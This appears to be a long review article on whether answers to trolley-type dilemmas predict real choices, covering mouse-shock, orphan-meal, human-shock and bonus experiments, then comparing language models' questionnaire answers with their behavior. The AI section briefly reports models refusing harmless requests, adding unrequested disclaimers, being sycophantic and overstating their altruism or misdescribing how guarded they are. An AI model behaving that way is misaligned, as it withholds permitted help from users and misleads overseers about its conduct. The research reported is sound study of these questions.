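The battery did predict how students experienced the real decision a week or two later. Those with higher scores reported less doubt and discomfort afterward, and among students who pressed the button, those with higher scores pressed it sooner. Converted into correlations, these links are about −.23 for doubt, −.32 for discomfort and −.19 for the time taken. A link with the score may have been easier to detect in ratings of doubt and discomfort, which differed from student to student, than in a choice that five out of six students made the same way.

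Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas "has little predictive value for actual behavior". In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, however, they describe the dilemmas as measuring something closely related to real moral thinking.

### Is 1.35 different from 2.14?

The table does not show that dilemma answers predict imagined choices better than real ones, because a link can be significant in one group and nonsignificant in another without the links being different. One p-value could be .049 and the other .051, with practically the same link in both groups. To claim a difference, researchers have to test the difference itself. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, found 157 articles in which researchers might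 have been tempted to skip this test. In 79 of them, the researchers had skipped it.

Bostyn and colleagues didn't report the test either, but their published figures are enough for a rough version. Odds ratios are easier to compare as logarithms, which are 0.30 for the real choice and 0.76 for the written one. The article also gives a z value for each, which is the logarithm divided by its standard error (the typical size of the error that chance produces in an estimate). Dividing the logarithm by z therefore gives the standard error:

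real choice: 0.30 / 0.83 = 0.36

written choice: 0.76 / 2.17 = 0.35

difference: 0.76 − 0.30 = 0.46, with a standard error of √(0.36² + 0.35²) = 0.50

The difference is smaller than its standard error (z is about 0.9), and chance would produce one at least this large about 36% of the time. In one of four commentaries on the experiment, Evans and Brandt (2019) ran the proper test on the original data and got almost the same result, a difference of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.48 (p = .32).

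The result for the real choice is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.66 to 2.7. That range includes both 1, which would mean no link, and the 2.14 from the written version. As a correlation, the estimate is about .08, with an interval from roughly −.10 to .25. Most correlations between moral questionnaires and observed behavior are between .15 and .25, so the mouse experiment can't rule out a link of ordinary size.

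Replying to the commentaries, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study was too small for Evans and Brandt's test, but warned against concluding that the battery predicts real and imagined choices equally well. In their analogy, a company tests a new cancer drug on many patients and finds no effect, then adds data from a few patients who received a radiotherapy that works. The combined data may show an overall benefit and no significant difference between the treatments, but that wouldn't prove that the drug works. The analogy is sound. The data don't show that the battery predicts real choices, or that it predicts real choices worse than imagined ones.

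Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. The students who imagined the choice did so right after rating ten similar dilemmas, while those who faced the real choice made it one to two weeks later in a different place. Some of the first group may have tried to be consistent with the answers they had just given, and some of the second group may have changed their minds. Either could make the ratings predict the imagined choice better than the real one, even if it didn't matter whether the shocks were real.

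### How large a link could the experiment have detected?

Bostyn and Roets defended their main result by citing the study's power, the chance of getting a significant result if a link of a given size exists. They put it at 80% for an odds ratio of 1.74 and 97% for an odds ratio of 2.14. If the 97% figure were right, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a link as strong as the one in the written version.

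Hsieh, Bloch and Larsen (1998), in *A Simple Method of Sample Size Calculation for Linear and Logistic Regression*, provide a formula for checking such claims. Rearranged, it gives the z value that researchers can expect:

expected z = ln(odds ratio per standard deviation) × √(n × p × (1 − p))

Here n is the number of participants and p is the proportion who make a particular choice. The product p × (1 − p) is largest when people split evenly and shrinks as the split becomes lopsided. With an even split, n × p × (1 − p) for 192 students would be 192 × .50 × .50 = 48. With a split of 84% to 16%, it is only about 26, the same as for 103 students who split evenly. This range restriction helps explain why the standard errors for the real and written choices were almost equal, although more than twice as many students made the real choice.

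Before the experiment, Bostyn and colleagues calculated that 200 students would give them 95% power to detect an odds ratio of 1.68 if the students' choices split evenly, and 75% power if they split 85 to 15, the most uneven split they considered. The actual split was almost that uneven.

The formula reproduces the power figures in the reply exactly, but only if the odds ratios are per standard deviation. The published odds ratio of 2.14 is per point on the five-point scale. If the published ratios were per standard deviation, the standard error for the real choice should have been about 0.20, not 0.36. In the laboratory group a standard deviation was only 0.70 points, so 2.14 per point equals about 1.70 per standard deviation, which is harder to detect.

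| Assumption | Power to detect the link found in the written version |
| --- | --- |
| 2.14 per standard deviation, as the reply assumes | 97% |
| 2.14 per point, converted to standard deviations | 77% |
| 2.14 per point, with the standard error from the published result | 56% |

The last row is lower because the real data were less precise than the formula predicts. The analysis also included age, gender and the second set of ratings. Adding variables that overlap with the battery score reduces precision somewhat, though probably not enough to explain the whole difference. Under the most realistic of these assumptions, the experiment had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the written version.

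The reply also treats an odds ratio of 1.74 as roughly equal to a correlation of .15, which would mean that the study had 80% power to detect quite a weak link. But Hsieh and colleagues also give a formula for correlations. With 192 people, that formula gives about 55% power to detect a correlation of .15, and the correlation has to be about .20 for the power to reach 80%.

The null results for the personality questionnaires have the same weakness. In the laboratory group, none of the measures of empathy, moral identity, psychopathic traits and enjoyment of difficult thinking predicted the real choice. The result for psychopathic traits attracted interest because people with more of them tend to approve of sacrifices in hypothetical dilemmas (r = .24 with the battery score). Some psychologists had taken this to mean that approval comes from not caring about the victim. Bostyn and colleagues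 suggest that students who pressed the real button were trying to reduce harm. That may be true, but empathy doesn't clearly favor either option when there are mice in both cages. Students with more empathy for animals felt more uncomfortable (r = .28) but were no more or less likely to press the button.

### Did the data favor no link?

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no link, so Bostyn and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor. It was 5.61 in favor of no link, meaning the data were 5.61 times as likely if there was no link as if there was one.

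The Bayes factor depends on how strong a link researchers consider plausible before seeing the data, which they express as a probability distribution called a prior. Bostyn and colleagues chose a very wide prior. It gives a 50% chance to links so strong that a single point on the battery would multiply or divide the odds by nearly seven or more. If the true effect is modest, the data will tend to favor the hypothesis of no link, because the alternative expects much larger effects. With a narrower prior, under which about two thirds of the plausible odds ratios lie between 0.6 and 1.65, a rough calculation from the same published figures gives a Bayes factor of only about 1.4, which is hardly evidence.

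Evans and Brandt used the same wide prior for the difference between the two links and got a Bayes factor of 3.47 in favor of no difference. Bostyn and Roets responded with a Bayes factor of 5.11 in favor of a stronger link in the written version. They divided 5.11 by 3.47 and concluded that a stronger link in the written version was about 1.5 times more credible than no difference.

That division doesn't work because the prior already gave a 50% chance to the link being stronger on paper, so the data could at most have doubled that chance, not multiplied it by 5.11. The 5.11 therefore seems to come from comparing a stronger link on paper with a weaker one, not with an equal one. If so, a direct comparison favors no difference over a stronger link on paper by about two to one. This is also weak evidence, and it depends on the same wide prior.

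Plunkett and Greene (2019) questioned the null result for a different reason. Most dilemma studies ask for a single judgment of the sacrifice, so people weigh both options before they answer. Bostyn and colleagues had people rate each option separately and entered both ratings in their analysis. They reported the rating for making the sacrifice in their main result, but mentioned the rating for refusing it only in an endnote. The rating for refusing came closer to predicting the real choice (p = .081), and in the expected direction.

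Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other to measure how much each student preferred the sacrifice. This difference predicted the real choice with an odds ratio of 1.56 per point (p = .077), which corresponds to a correlation of about .15. The Bayes factor of 0.95 favored neither hypothesis, and Plunkett and Greene concluded that the experiment provides no strong evidence for or against a link.

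Bostyn and Roets objected that approving of a sacrifice and approving of refusal may come from separate mental processes, in which case subtracting one rating from the other makes little sense. They added that their own analysis had already included both ratings, and that the rating of refusal didn't predict the written choice either. Their objections are reasonable, particularly since Plunkett and Greene chose their measure after the data were public. But a fair test of whether the dilemmas predict the real choice should use both ratings. A rough joint test without the subtraction gives p ≈ .12, which is not significant but is closer to significance than the headline result of p = .406.

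### Can mice stand in for people?

The ten dilemmas were about killing people, mostly in direct and personal ways such as pushing someone, while the real choice was whether to press a button that would hurt a mouse. Compatibility between the questions and the act was therefore low, which usually weakens prediction. Bostyn and colleagues reply that the same dilemmas did predict the written choice about mice, and that the less personal dilemmas predicted the mouse choices no better than the personal ones. These results show that the battery has some relevance to choices about mice, but not that it would predict a real choice about people equally poorly.

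They used mice because they thought human victims would have to agree to the shocks, which would make them unlike the unwilling victims in a trolley problem. They also thought people treat animals much as they treat humans outside their own group. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, doubt that this holds for trolley-type choices. They also point out that they had done real-life trolley research earlier, and that when the harm was a child losing a meal, fewer people made the sacrifice than said they would, the opposite of what happened with the mice. Bostyn and Roets said they regretted not citing this work, but they think causing pain to a creature in the same room is very different from taking away a benefit that the experiment itself provides.

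Colman and colleagues also ask whether the students believed in the shocks. Milgram's obedience experiments, which used fake shocks, are so famous that students who see an electroshock machine in a psychology laboratory may well suspect a trick. Afterward, students rated how sure they had been that no shocks would occur, from 0% to 100%. The average was 55%, but only 12 were completely certain, and students' discomfort averaged 5.34 on a seven-point scale.

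Bostyn and Roets reply that the results didn't change when they removed the most skeptical students or accounted for everyone's level of skepticism. But a study with so little power to detect the main link would have even less power to detect whether that link differed between believers and skeptics. The students' doubts are a good reason to call the choice only partly real. If students thought that pressing the button probably did nothing, their choices may be weaker evidence of what they would do to an animal they were sure would suffer.

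### What trolley dilemmas are for

Colman and colleagues also objected that Bostyn's team never asked students whether shocking the single mouse was morally right. The team asked one group what they would do and watched what the other group did. A student can press the button while thinking it wrong, so a complete test would need a moral judgment about the same act.

Plunkett and Greene also argue that trolley dilemmas were never mainly meant to predict what individuals will do. Psychologists use them mostly to find out why the same person approves of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the man. Greene argues that people weigh costs and benefits in both cases, but that pushing someone also provokes a strong emotional reaction against the act. As evidence, Plunkett and Greene cite studies in which patients with brain damage that weakens emotional responses approved of pushing more often.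 They compare expecting dilemmas to predict individual behavior to criticizing an optical illusion for failing to measure eyesight.

The comparison works for research on mental processes, where a dilemma could be useful even if everyone answered it the same way. It doesn't help anyone who uses dilemma answers to judge a particular person's character. Greene's theory also has some trouble explaining why fewer students refused when the choice was real. Bostyn and colleagues argue that the theory predicts more refusals in that case, because emotions run higher. Supporters of the theory could respond that pressing a button provokes less emotion than pushing someone, and that the sight of five mice about to be hurt is upsetting too.

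Bostyn and Roets also discuss a commentary that accepts their findings but argues that the dilemmas are still useful. Few people ever face a trolley-like decision, but nearly everyone judges others who make hard choices, and hypothetical cases can show how people make those judgments. Bostyn and Roets largely agree, though they think such decisions are more common than the commentary suggests, and they include white lies, which involve a small wrong for the sake of a greater good. But they maintain that psychologists can't build theories of moral behavior on hypothetical answers alone.

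Bostyn and Roets also stood by their claim that the dilemmas have little predictive value, arguing that it hardly matters whether the link in their data was absent or merely small. That is fair for judging one student, but the difference matters a great deal for deciding whether dilemma answers contain any information about behavior, and 192 lopsided choices are too few to answer that question. Bostyn and Roets called for large replications by other laboratories. In their group's later experiment with human victims, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, answers to traditional dilemmas did predict what people did.

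## What did trolley experiments with human victims or real money find?

Four years before the mouse experiment, Gold, Colman and Pulford, researchers in Leicester, ran trolley problems in which real people lost something. For *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* (2014), they set aside enough money to buy a meal for each of several children at a Ugandan orphanage. Participants read about the children, then watched a ball move across a screen toward photos of five of them, who would lose their meals if it got there. Participants had 11 seconds to click a switch if they wanted to send the ball toward a sixth child instead. The researchers really did take away the meals that children lost through participants' choices, and they donated the rest of the money.

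In the real task, 80% of the British participants and 49% of the Chinese participants clicked the switch. When other people read a description of the experiment, 91% of the British and 73% of the Chinese said they would click. These forecasts were too high for both groups but correctly showed a higher rate among the British. The procedure may explain part of the gap. Anyone who took longer than 11 seconds counted as refusing, and the Chinese participants read the description in Chinese but did the real task in English.

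After choosing, participants rated how right or wrong it was to click. Excluding neutral ratings, 70% of the British and 48% of the Chinese considered it right, close to the shares who had clicked. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference, but their test compared only totals, which can match even if many participants' ratings didn't match their choices. Participants may also have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just done.

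The people who read the description also answered the standard trolley problem and a similar question about a game show. Of the 55 British respondents, 42 said they would divert the trolley and 25 called diverting it morally wrong, so at least 12 said they would do something they considered wrong. What people said they would do in one scenario only weakly predicted what they said they would do in another. Cronbach's alpha across the three scenarios was .38, which implies an average correlation of about .17 between pairs of answers.

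### Judging an act and doing it

Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, used a quiz to compare judgments with choices. They stopped the game once six players had each won at least £10 and announced that five of them were about to lose their money. Some of the other people in the room could press a button that would let the five keep their winnings but make the sixth player lose theirs. The rest said whether someone in that position should press it.

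Of the 58 people who had the choice, 45 (78%) pressed the button. Among the observers who took a side, only 57% thought the person choosing should press it. Those who had the choice rated pressing the button 4.22 on average, on a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 9 (definitely right). Gold and colleagues suggest that many people may have acted against their own judgment, or that having the power to decide changes what people think they ought to do.

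However, the average rating doesn't prove that many people did what they thought was wrong. If all 13 people who didn't press the button gave the lowest possible rating, those who pressed it would have averaged about 5.15, just above neutral.

In *Do as I say, don't do as I do*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2015) used the orphans' meals again to compare two ways of causing the same loss. Some participants could save the five meals by clicking the switch. Others had to drag the sixth child's photo into the ball's path, much like pushing a man off the footbridge. More people considered clicking permissible than dragging, but the number who acted did not differ significantly between the two. The researchers think that people can regard an act as right and still feel that it involves doing something discreditable, and that people also weigh reasons other than morality.

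In the same experiment, people's ratings of how right it was to act were related to what they did. Colman and colleagues later cited this when they called it possible, "even likely", that hypothetical judgments predict real behavior. This support is only indirect, because participants were rating a real decision, not a hypothetical one. To test whether hypothetical judgments predict behavior, researchers have to record people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas and later give the same people a real choice.

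### Two people or one

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn's group ran a trolley experiment with human victims. Across two studies, 794 participants first answered a set of traditional dilemmas, such as whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout knowing that the bombs would also hit a nearby kindergarten. They then chose who would receive a painful but safe electric shock.

In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay for the magazine Psyche, Bostyn writes that the real choice took place two weeks later. Three people who were working with the researchers sat in the laboratory with electrodes on their wrists, and two of them were about to get a real shock. The participant could do nothing or redirect the shock to the third person by going over, making eye contact and pressing a button on that person's shoulder.

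Answers to the traditional dilemmas did predict what people chose. In the abstract, the researchers call the link moderate without giving a figure, while Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in his essay. Both descriptions could fit the same number. Funder and Ozer call a correlation of .20 medium, but it falls between small (.10) and medium (.30) in the statistician Jacob Cohen's older scheme.

*Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that the answers predicted behavior in a sample of 438 participants. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about .09 to be statistically significant, which suggests a rough lower limit. The true correlation is probably between .10 and .30, and Bostyn's wording points to the lower half of that range.

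With all 794 participants, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .10. The mouse experiment had 192 participants, which gave it the same chance only for correlations of about .20 or more. The questions also matched the act better than in the mouse experiment, since both were about harming people.

In the first study, some participants had to act up close and others could act from a distance. The second varied whether the potential victims were men or women. Neither difference significantly affected what people chose. How directly a person causes harm has a large effect on judgments of hypothetical cases, as the switch and footbridge versions show, but it had no clear effect on real choices in either the distance experiment or the one comparing clicking and dragging.

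### When people chose again

After the first decision, participants watched the volunteers get their shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched (35% in the earlier version of the paper). Bostyn writes that knowing someone's first decision "told us nothing" about what they might choose the second time. That seems to contradict the switching rate, because about two thirds made the same choice both times.

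The two statements are compatible if one option was much more popular than the other. Two people picked at random will often make the same choice simply because most people make it, and the same goes for one person's two choices. Suppose that a share p of participants picks the popular option each time, and that the first choice is unrelated to the second. Then:

share who switch = p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

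This equals 35% when p is about 77%. For 1,000 people, the result would be:

| | Popular option the second time | Other option the second time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Popular option the first time (774 people) | 599 | 175 |
| Other option the first time (226 people) | 175 | 51 |

In this example, 650 people repeat their choice, but the correlation between the two choices is 0, because 77% of people pick the popular option the second time, whatever they chose the first time. If the two options had been equally popular, the same amount of switching would have given a correlation of .30. The 77% is calculated rather than published. It is the split that produces both 650 repeated choices and a correlation of 0, assuming the split was the same on both occasions.

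### What one act reveals about a person

A person's first choice didn't predict the second, probably because the situation had changed. By the second choice, some of the volunteers had already been in pain and others had not. The choices must still reflect some lasting disposition, because otherwise the answers from two weeks earlier couldn't have predicted behavior.

Most participants who switched wanted to spread the harm fairly. One said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." People who care only about the number of victims have reason to repeat their first choice, but people who care about taking turns have reason to reverse it, and across a group these tendencies can cancel out. The correlation between the two choices is therefore a poor estimate of how reliable a single act is, because estimating that requires comparable occasions.

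People also had different reasons for letting the pair be shocked. Some refused on principle to harm anyone. Others thought that pain is easier to bear in company, and that the third person was already unlucky to be sitting alone. Some wanted to leave the outcome to fate so that they wouldn't be responsible for it. Researchers have traditionally classed all of these choices as deontological, though only the refusal on principle clearly fits the label.

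Respondents gave similar reasons in the written trolley problem about the runaway train. Six of the 13 British respondents who would not pull the lever mentioned responsibility, and five of the 16 Chinese respondents who would not pull it mentioned destiny, fate or nature. People may invent reasons after the fact, so these explanations are imperfect evidence of why they chose as they did.

Someone who redirects the shock is probably more willing than average to harm one person to spare two, but that single choice doesn't show how they would act if the details were different. If the pair sat in separate rooms, for example, a participant who had spared the third person out of concern about loneliness would no longer have that reason, while one who refuses to harm anyone would still not redirect the shock. Researchers could distinguish between such people by giving them a series of choices with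 different arrangements.

### Lost bonuses, years later

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered six hypothetical trolley dilemmas online four to five years earlier, the longest gap between answers and actions in these experiments. This time the screen showed bags of money on the tracks, each representing another participant's $1 bonus. The trolley would destroy the bags on the main track unless the participant pulled a lever, which would send it into the bags on the side track instead.

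Each participant made 15 choices, with zero, one, three or five bags on each track. The computer then picked one scenario to count and, in each group, one participant whose decision would apply to the others. That participant's own bonus was safe, so nobody could gain by being selfish.

Dickinson classified people as utilitarian if they always destroyed as few bonuses as possible in the 12 scenarios where the two choices destroyed different numbers. He also recorded whether they ever left the lever alone when pulling it would have saved bonuses overall (a harmful omission) and whether they ever pulled it when doing so saved none overall (a harmful commission). He calls both immoral, which is debatable for some omissions, such as refusing to sacrifice one person's bonus to save five others. Dickinson acknowledges a moral argument for either choice.

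He sorted the old hypothetical answers in the same way and tested whether they predicted the new choices, after accounting for age, sex and several other characteristics:

| Choice with real bonuses | Increase in probability for people who had made the same kind of choice before | One-tailed p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always utilitarian | 13 percentage points | .003 |
| Always utilitarian when both tracks had bags | 7 points | .058 |
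| At least one harmful omission | 18 points | .035 |
| At least one harmful commission, including ties | 13 points | .072 |
| At least one harmful commission, excluding ties | 5 points | Not significant |

A one-tailed test checks for a link only in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. This is legitimate because Dickinson had registered his prediction in advance. But he ran five overlapping tests, and a common correction for that would require a p-value below .01. Only the result for being always utilitarian meets that threshold. The result for omissions is also fragile because only about 14 people committed one.

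A rough conversion from the p-values gives correlations of about .16 for always being utilitarian and .11 for omissions. These are low, but they are over a gap of four to five years. In Schwartz's study of volunteering, the correlation between feeling obliged to help and agreeing to help was only .13 after six months.

Carelessness could explain part of the link. Someone who destroyed five bonuses when they could have destroyed none by doing nothing may have misread the screen, and one such mistake in 12 scenarios was enough to stop a person from counting as utilitarian. People who rush through surveys may have done so on both occasions. The link was weaker, with a correlation of about .09, in the scenarios with bags on both tracks, which are the ones that resemble a trolley problem.

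The results on thinking style are also consistent with some carelessness. Participants took a six-question test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to check an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. Each extra correct answer was associated with a probability of always being utilitarian that was 3 percentage points higher, and a probability of at least one harmful commission, including ties, that was 6 points lower. Dickinson suggests that reflection may help explain why hypothetical choices predict real ones. It doesn't easily explain the utilitarian result, though, because people with higher scores were less likely to be utilitarian in the hypothetical dilemmas. His main analysis already controlled for these scores, so any carelessness they measure can't explain the link that remained between hypothetical and real choices.

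### Personality was a poorer guide

Dickinson also had personality questionnaires from the earlier study. They measured four "dark" traits (sadism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) and three "light" ones (humanism, faith in humanity and Kantianism, a commitment to treating people as more than a means). They had predicted who would make immoral or utilitarian choices in the hypothetical dilemmas. He expected people with darker traits to make more harmful choices when real bonuses were at stake too.

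Participants with above-average dark scores were less likely to commit a harmful omission than the rest (about 2.6% compared with 6.8%), the opposite of what the researcher had predicted. Dark traits had no clear link to harmful commissions, and light traits predicted none of the choices. About 80% of the participants came from the darkest and lightest quarters of the original sample, which should have made any effect of personality easier to detect.

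People's earlier trolley answers predicted their real choices better than the trait questionnaires did. Compatibility is a likely reason. The hypothetical and real tasks had the same tracks, lever and two options, while a question about sadism or faith in humanity has little to do with whether to destroy one bonus or three. The scenarios also gave people with dark traits nothing to gain, and in economic games traits matter more when the situation gives people a chance to act on them.

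Trolley answers may also predict a different kind of act. Dickinson reports that in an earlier experiment, from 2019, he and Masclet found that hypothetical trolley responses predicted antisocial choices with real consequences in a separate task. That study also varied how many people stood on each track, so some answers revealed a willingness to cause harm for no benefit, which the standard five-against-one dilemma can't measure.

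### Is there a link between trolley answers and real choices?

The evidence now favors a weak positive link between questionnaire answers and behavior over no link. The correlation was about .08 in Bostyn and colleagues' mouse experiment, and the most comparable estimate from the experiment with bonuses is about .09. Weighted by sample size, these average about .09. If there were no link, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 6% of the time, so these two experiments by themselves would be suggestive but not convincing. The human-shock experiment makes the case much stronger because it is larger than the other two combined and its victims were people in the same room.

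This result is also more credible because it came from researchers who had argued that dilemmas have little predictive value and had no obvious reason to favor a positive finding. Dickinson describes the results of the mouse research, which Bostyn's group repeated in 2025, as mixed. A true correlation of .10 to .20 would make mixed results likely in experiments with about 200 people.

The gap between hypothetical and real choice rates ran in opposite directions in the experiments with mice and with orphans' meals, so researchers can't correct hypothetical answers by adding or subtracting a fixed percentage. They need data on real choices of the same kind.

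Even if a link of this size is real, it does little to predict what one person will do. Suppose 80% of people would redirect a shock from two victims to one, half of all people approve of such sacrifices in a questionnaire, and the correlation between approving and acting is .15. Then about 86% of those who approve would redirect the shock, compared with 74% of those who don't, so the best guess for anyone in either group is that they would redirect it.

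## How well do language models' answers predict their behavior, compared with people's?

People's scores on moral questionnaires usually correlate at about .15 to .25 with behavior that researchers observed directly. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups ran comparable tests on language models. Their correlations range from strongly negative to strongly positive, partly because the groups compared different things.

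Human studies usually compare people, for example by checking whether those with higher care scores help more. The closest equivalent for language models treats each model as one person and checks whether models with higher scores show more of the predicted behavior, which is useful to know when choosing between models. Other researchers study one model at a time, running it repeatedly under slightly different settings or in many situations, and check whether its answers rise and fall with its behavior. The two designs can give different results, just as a person may know which situations tempt them to lie and still be wrong about whether they lie more than their neighbors.

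### Moral values and moral advice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They then asked the models for advice on 227 dilemmas, each related to one of the questionnaire's five moral concerns. In one authority dilemma, an employee wonders whether to tell colleagues about an event from which the boss has deliberately excluded them. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which course of action the advice supported, and its judgments matched human ones in 88 of 100 checks.

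For the 16 models that followed the instructions well enough, the correlations between questionnaire scores and advice were negative or weakly positive for all five concerns. A weak positive correlation is ordinary for people. In the larger Swedish study, care and fairness scores correlated at .20 with answering extra questions for charity. The models' negative correlations are worse, but with only 16 models, chance can easily produce a weak correlation in either direction.

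The models also gave similar advice, so there was little variation for the questionnaire to predict. They favored authority in 23% to 34% of the relevant dilemmas and fairness in 59% to 71%. This is another case of range restriction, which would lower the correlation even if the questionnaire worked well.

Part of the problem was that the models' questionnaire answers depended on the order of the answer options. When Jung and colleagues reversed that order, only 40% to 72% of a model's answers stayed the same, whereas people's answers hardly change. Yet the models' scores correlated with their scores on other questionnaires much as people's do. For instance, models with higher authority scores tended to agree more strongly that women need men's protection (r = .43). A questionnaire can therefore correlate as expected with other questionnaires, which is a common test of validity, without predicting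 what a model will advise.

The same study found worse results for racism and sexism, with some strongly negative correlations. Models that scored as less racist tended to show a larger racial gap in their neighborhood recommendations, suggesting poorer areas to Black users than to white users. Larger models often had both the better score and the larger gap. The smallest models may choose neighborhoods more haphazardly, which would keep their gap small without making them fairer.

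The sexism result is harder to trust. Jung and colleagues counted stereotyped words in reference letters, and their list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman can therefore count as more stereotyped just because it says "her work" where a letter about a man would say "his work".

### Self-rated altruism

Among studies that compare models on a moral trait, *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) reports the highest correlation between answers and behavior. Andric had 24 models rate themselves on 15 statements about altruism and then choose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 scenarios, such as spending a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbor move. Self-ratings and choices correlated at .36 (95% confidence interval −.04 to .66, p = .081).

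That is about twice the average of .17 between moral identity and directly observed acts in people. But the interval includes both no link and a link stronger than almost any in the human research. The models also made only hypothetical choices, answering "A" or "B" as if advising a friend, so the study resembles the written version of the mouse experiment more than the real one. It tested whether models that describe themselves as altruistic also recommend altruism to others.

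Andric puts more weight on another result, that the models overstated their altruism. Their self-ratings averaged 77.5%, while they made the altruistic choice 65.6% of the time. The first figure is an average rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted into a percentage of the scale's range. Like a care score of 24 out of 30, it doesn't predict any particular rate of altruistic choices, and easier scenarios could have closed the gap. By contrast, the students who overestimated how many daffodils they would buy had forecast the same act that researchers then observed. Some of the "selfish" options may also be good advice. When a stranger is drowning, for example, swimming out counts as altruistic and waiting for help as selfish.

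### Questions that fit the behavior better

Broad questionnaires written for people don't closely match most of what a chatbot does, so a weak link between its answers and its behavior is unsurprising. Two studies reduced this mismatch by using questions written specifically for language models.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, took statements from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness and reworded them to be about giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a statement about recommending this to other people. From each statement, they generated realistic scenarios with two possible actions, one in line with the statement and one against it. They asked 25 models to rate the statements and to advise people in the scenarios.

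The comparison of self-ratings with advice used only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of human respondents preferred the same action, so that the models couldn't pick an obvious right answer. The self-ratings often failed to predict how the models ranked on a trait in their advice. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. As a loose comparison, people's empathy scores correlate at only .12 with their generosity and cooperation in economic games.

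Range restriction may have contributed here too. Even when people were evenly split on a scenario, on average at least 83% of responses from ten models of different families recommended the same action. Taubenfeld and colleagues are concerned about this uniformity because users who switch chatbots are unlikely to get a different opinion. The uniformity also makes it harder to find a questionnaire that distinguishes one model's advice from another's.

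The second study, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), replaced human traits with habits that matter in AI assistants, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Contreras wrote 300 questions about these habits, gave each one to 25 models 30 times, and built scales for five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. All five scales were highly reliable, with alphas of at least .93. He then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate 300 of them.

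The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at .09 on average, with a confidence interval from −.07 to .18. The best human comparison is probably moral identity, which correlates at .25 with other people's reports of how someone behaves. That is above the top of that interval, but the people giving those reports usually knew the person they described, while the raters in this study saw only a few responses from each model.

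Unreliable ratings don't explain the low average, because four of the five correlations were still between −.18 and .26 after a correction for unreliability. Guardedness is the strongest evidence of this. People rated it more reliably than the other traits, yet their ratings correlated with the models' self-descriptions at −.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at .40, but its interval also includes zero, and self-described verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (r = .12).

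Contreras also had AI models judge the responses. Self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's. The difference was barely significant (p = .04) in a single test. If it replicates, relying on AI judges could make a questionnaire look valid when human ratings would not support it. The risk is smaller in the two advice studies, where the AI judge only had to decide which action the advice supported and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

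### Intentions and behavior in the same conversation

The strongest positive results come from Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They suspected that earlier studies had found weak links between answers and behavior because those studies used the Big Five, which are broad personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They therefore used the Theory of Planned Behavior to write questions about one particular act. For example, a model might rate how strongly it intends to flip cards carefully in a certain card game.

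Eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 4 Maverick, answered such questions and did four tasks:

- In a card game, they decided how many cards to turn over, with a risk of losing points.
- In a test of sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma, saw someone disagree, and answered again. The researchers recorded how often they changed their answer.
- In a test of honesty, they answered factual questions, stated how confident they were, and then reviewed that confidence.
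- In a test of implicit bias, they sorted words in a way that can reveal stereotyped associations.

Each set of questions described a policy, such as playing safe or going for large gains. The model rated its attitude toward the policy and how strongly it intended to follow it, then did the task, which didn't mention the policy. The behavior score measured how well the model's conduct matched the policy. Each model did this 54 times, under two policies and 27 combinations of random seed, background instructions and temperature (how much chance affects its choice of words). The researchers correlated the ratings with the behavior scores across each model's 54 runs, then averaged the correlations over models.

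The average correlation between answers and behavior was .25 when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. Excluding the implicit-bias task, it was .40, close to the human figure of .47 for intentions and behavior. But the human correlation is across different people, often with days or weeks between the question and the act, while the .40 is across runs of a single model that had answered the questions moments earlier.

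The best Big Five traits reached correlations of only .06 to .07 on the other three tasks. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task, only three were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and two of those were in the wrong direction. It is unfair to compare these results with the much higher human figure of about .20 for broad traits and specific acts, because people differ in extraversion for lasting reasons, while one model's extraversion score changes from run to run mostly by chance. The planned-behavior questions had an advantage because they came in two versions about different policies, which created differences that could produce a correlation.

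Comparing the 11 models with one another gave a few stronger links. Models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks in the card game, as expected. But models with higher openness showed more implicit bias, the opposite of the prediction.

### The implicit-bias result

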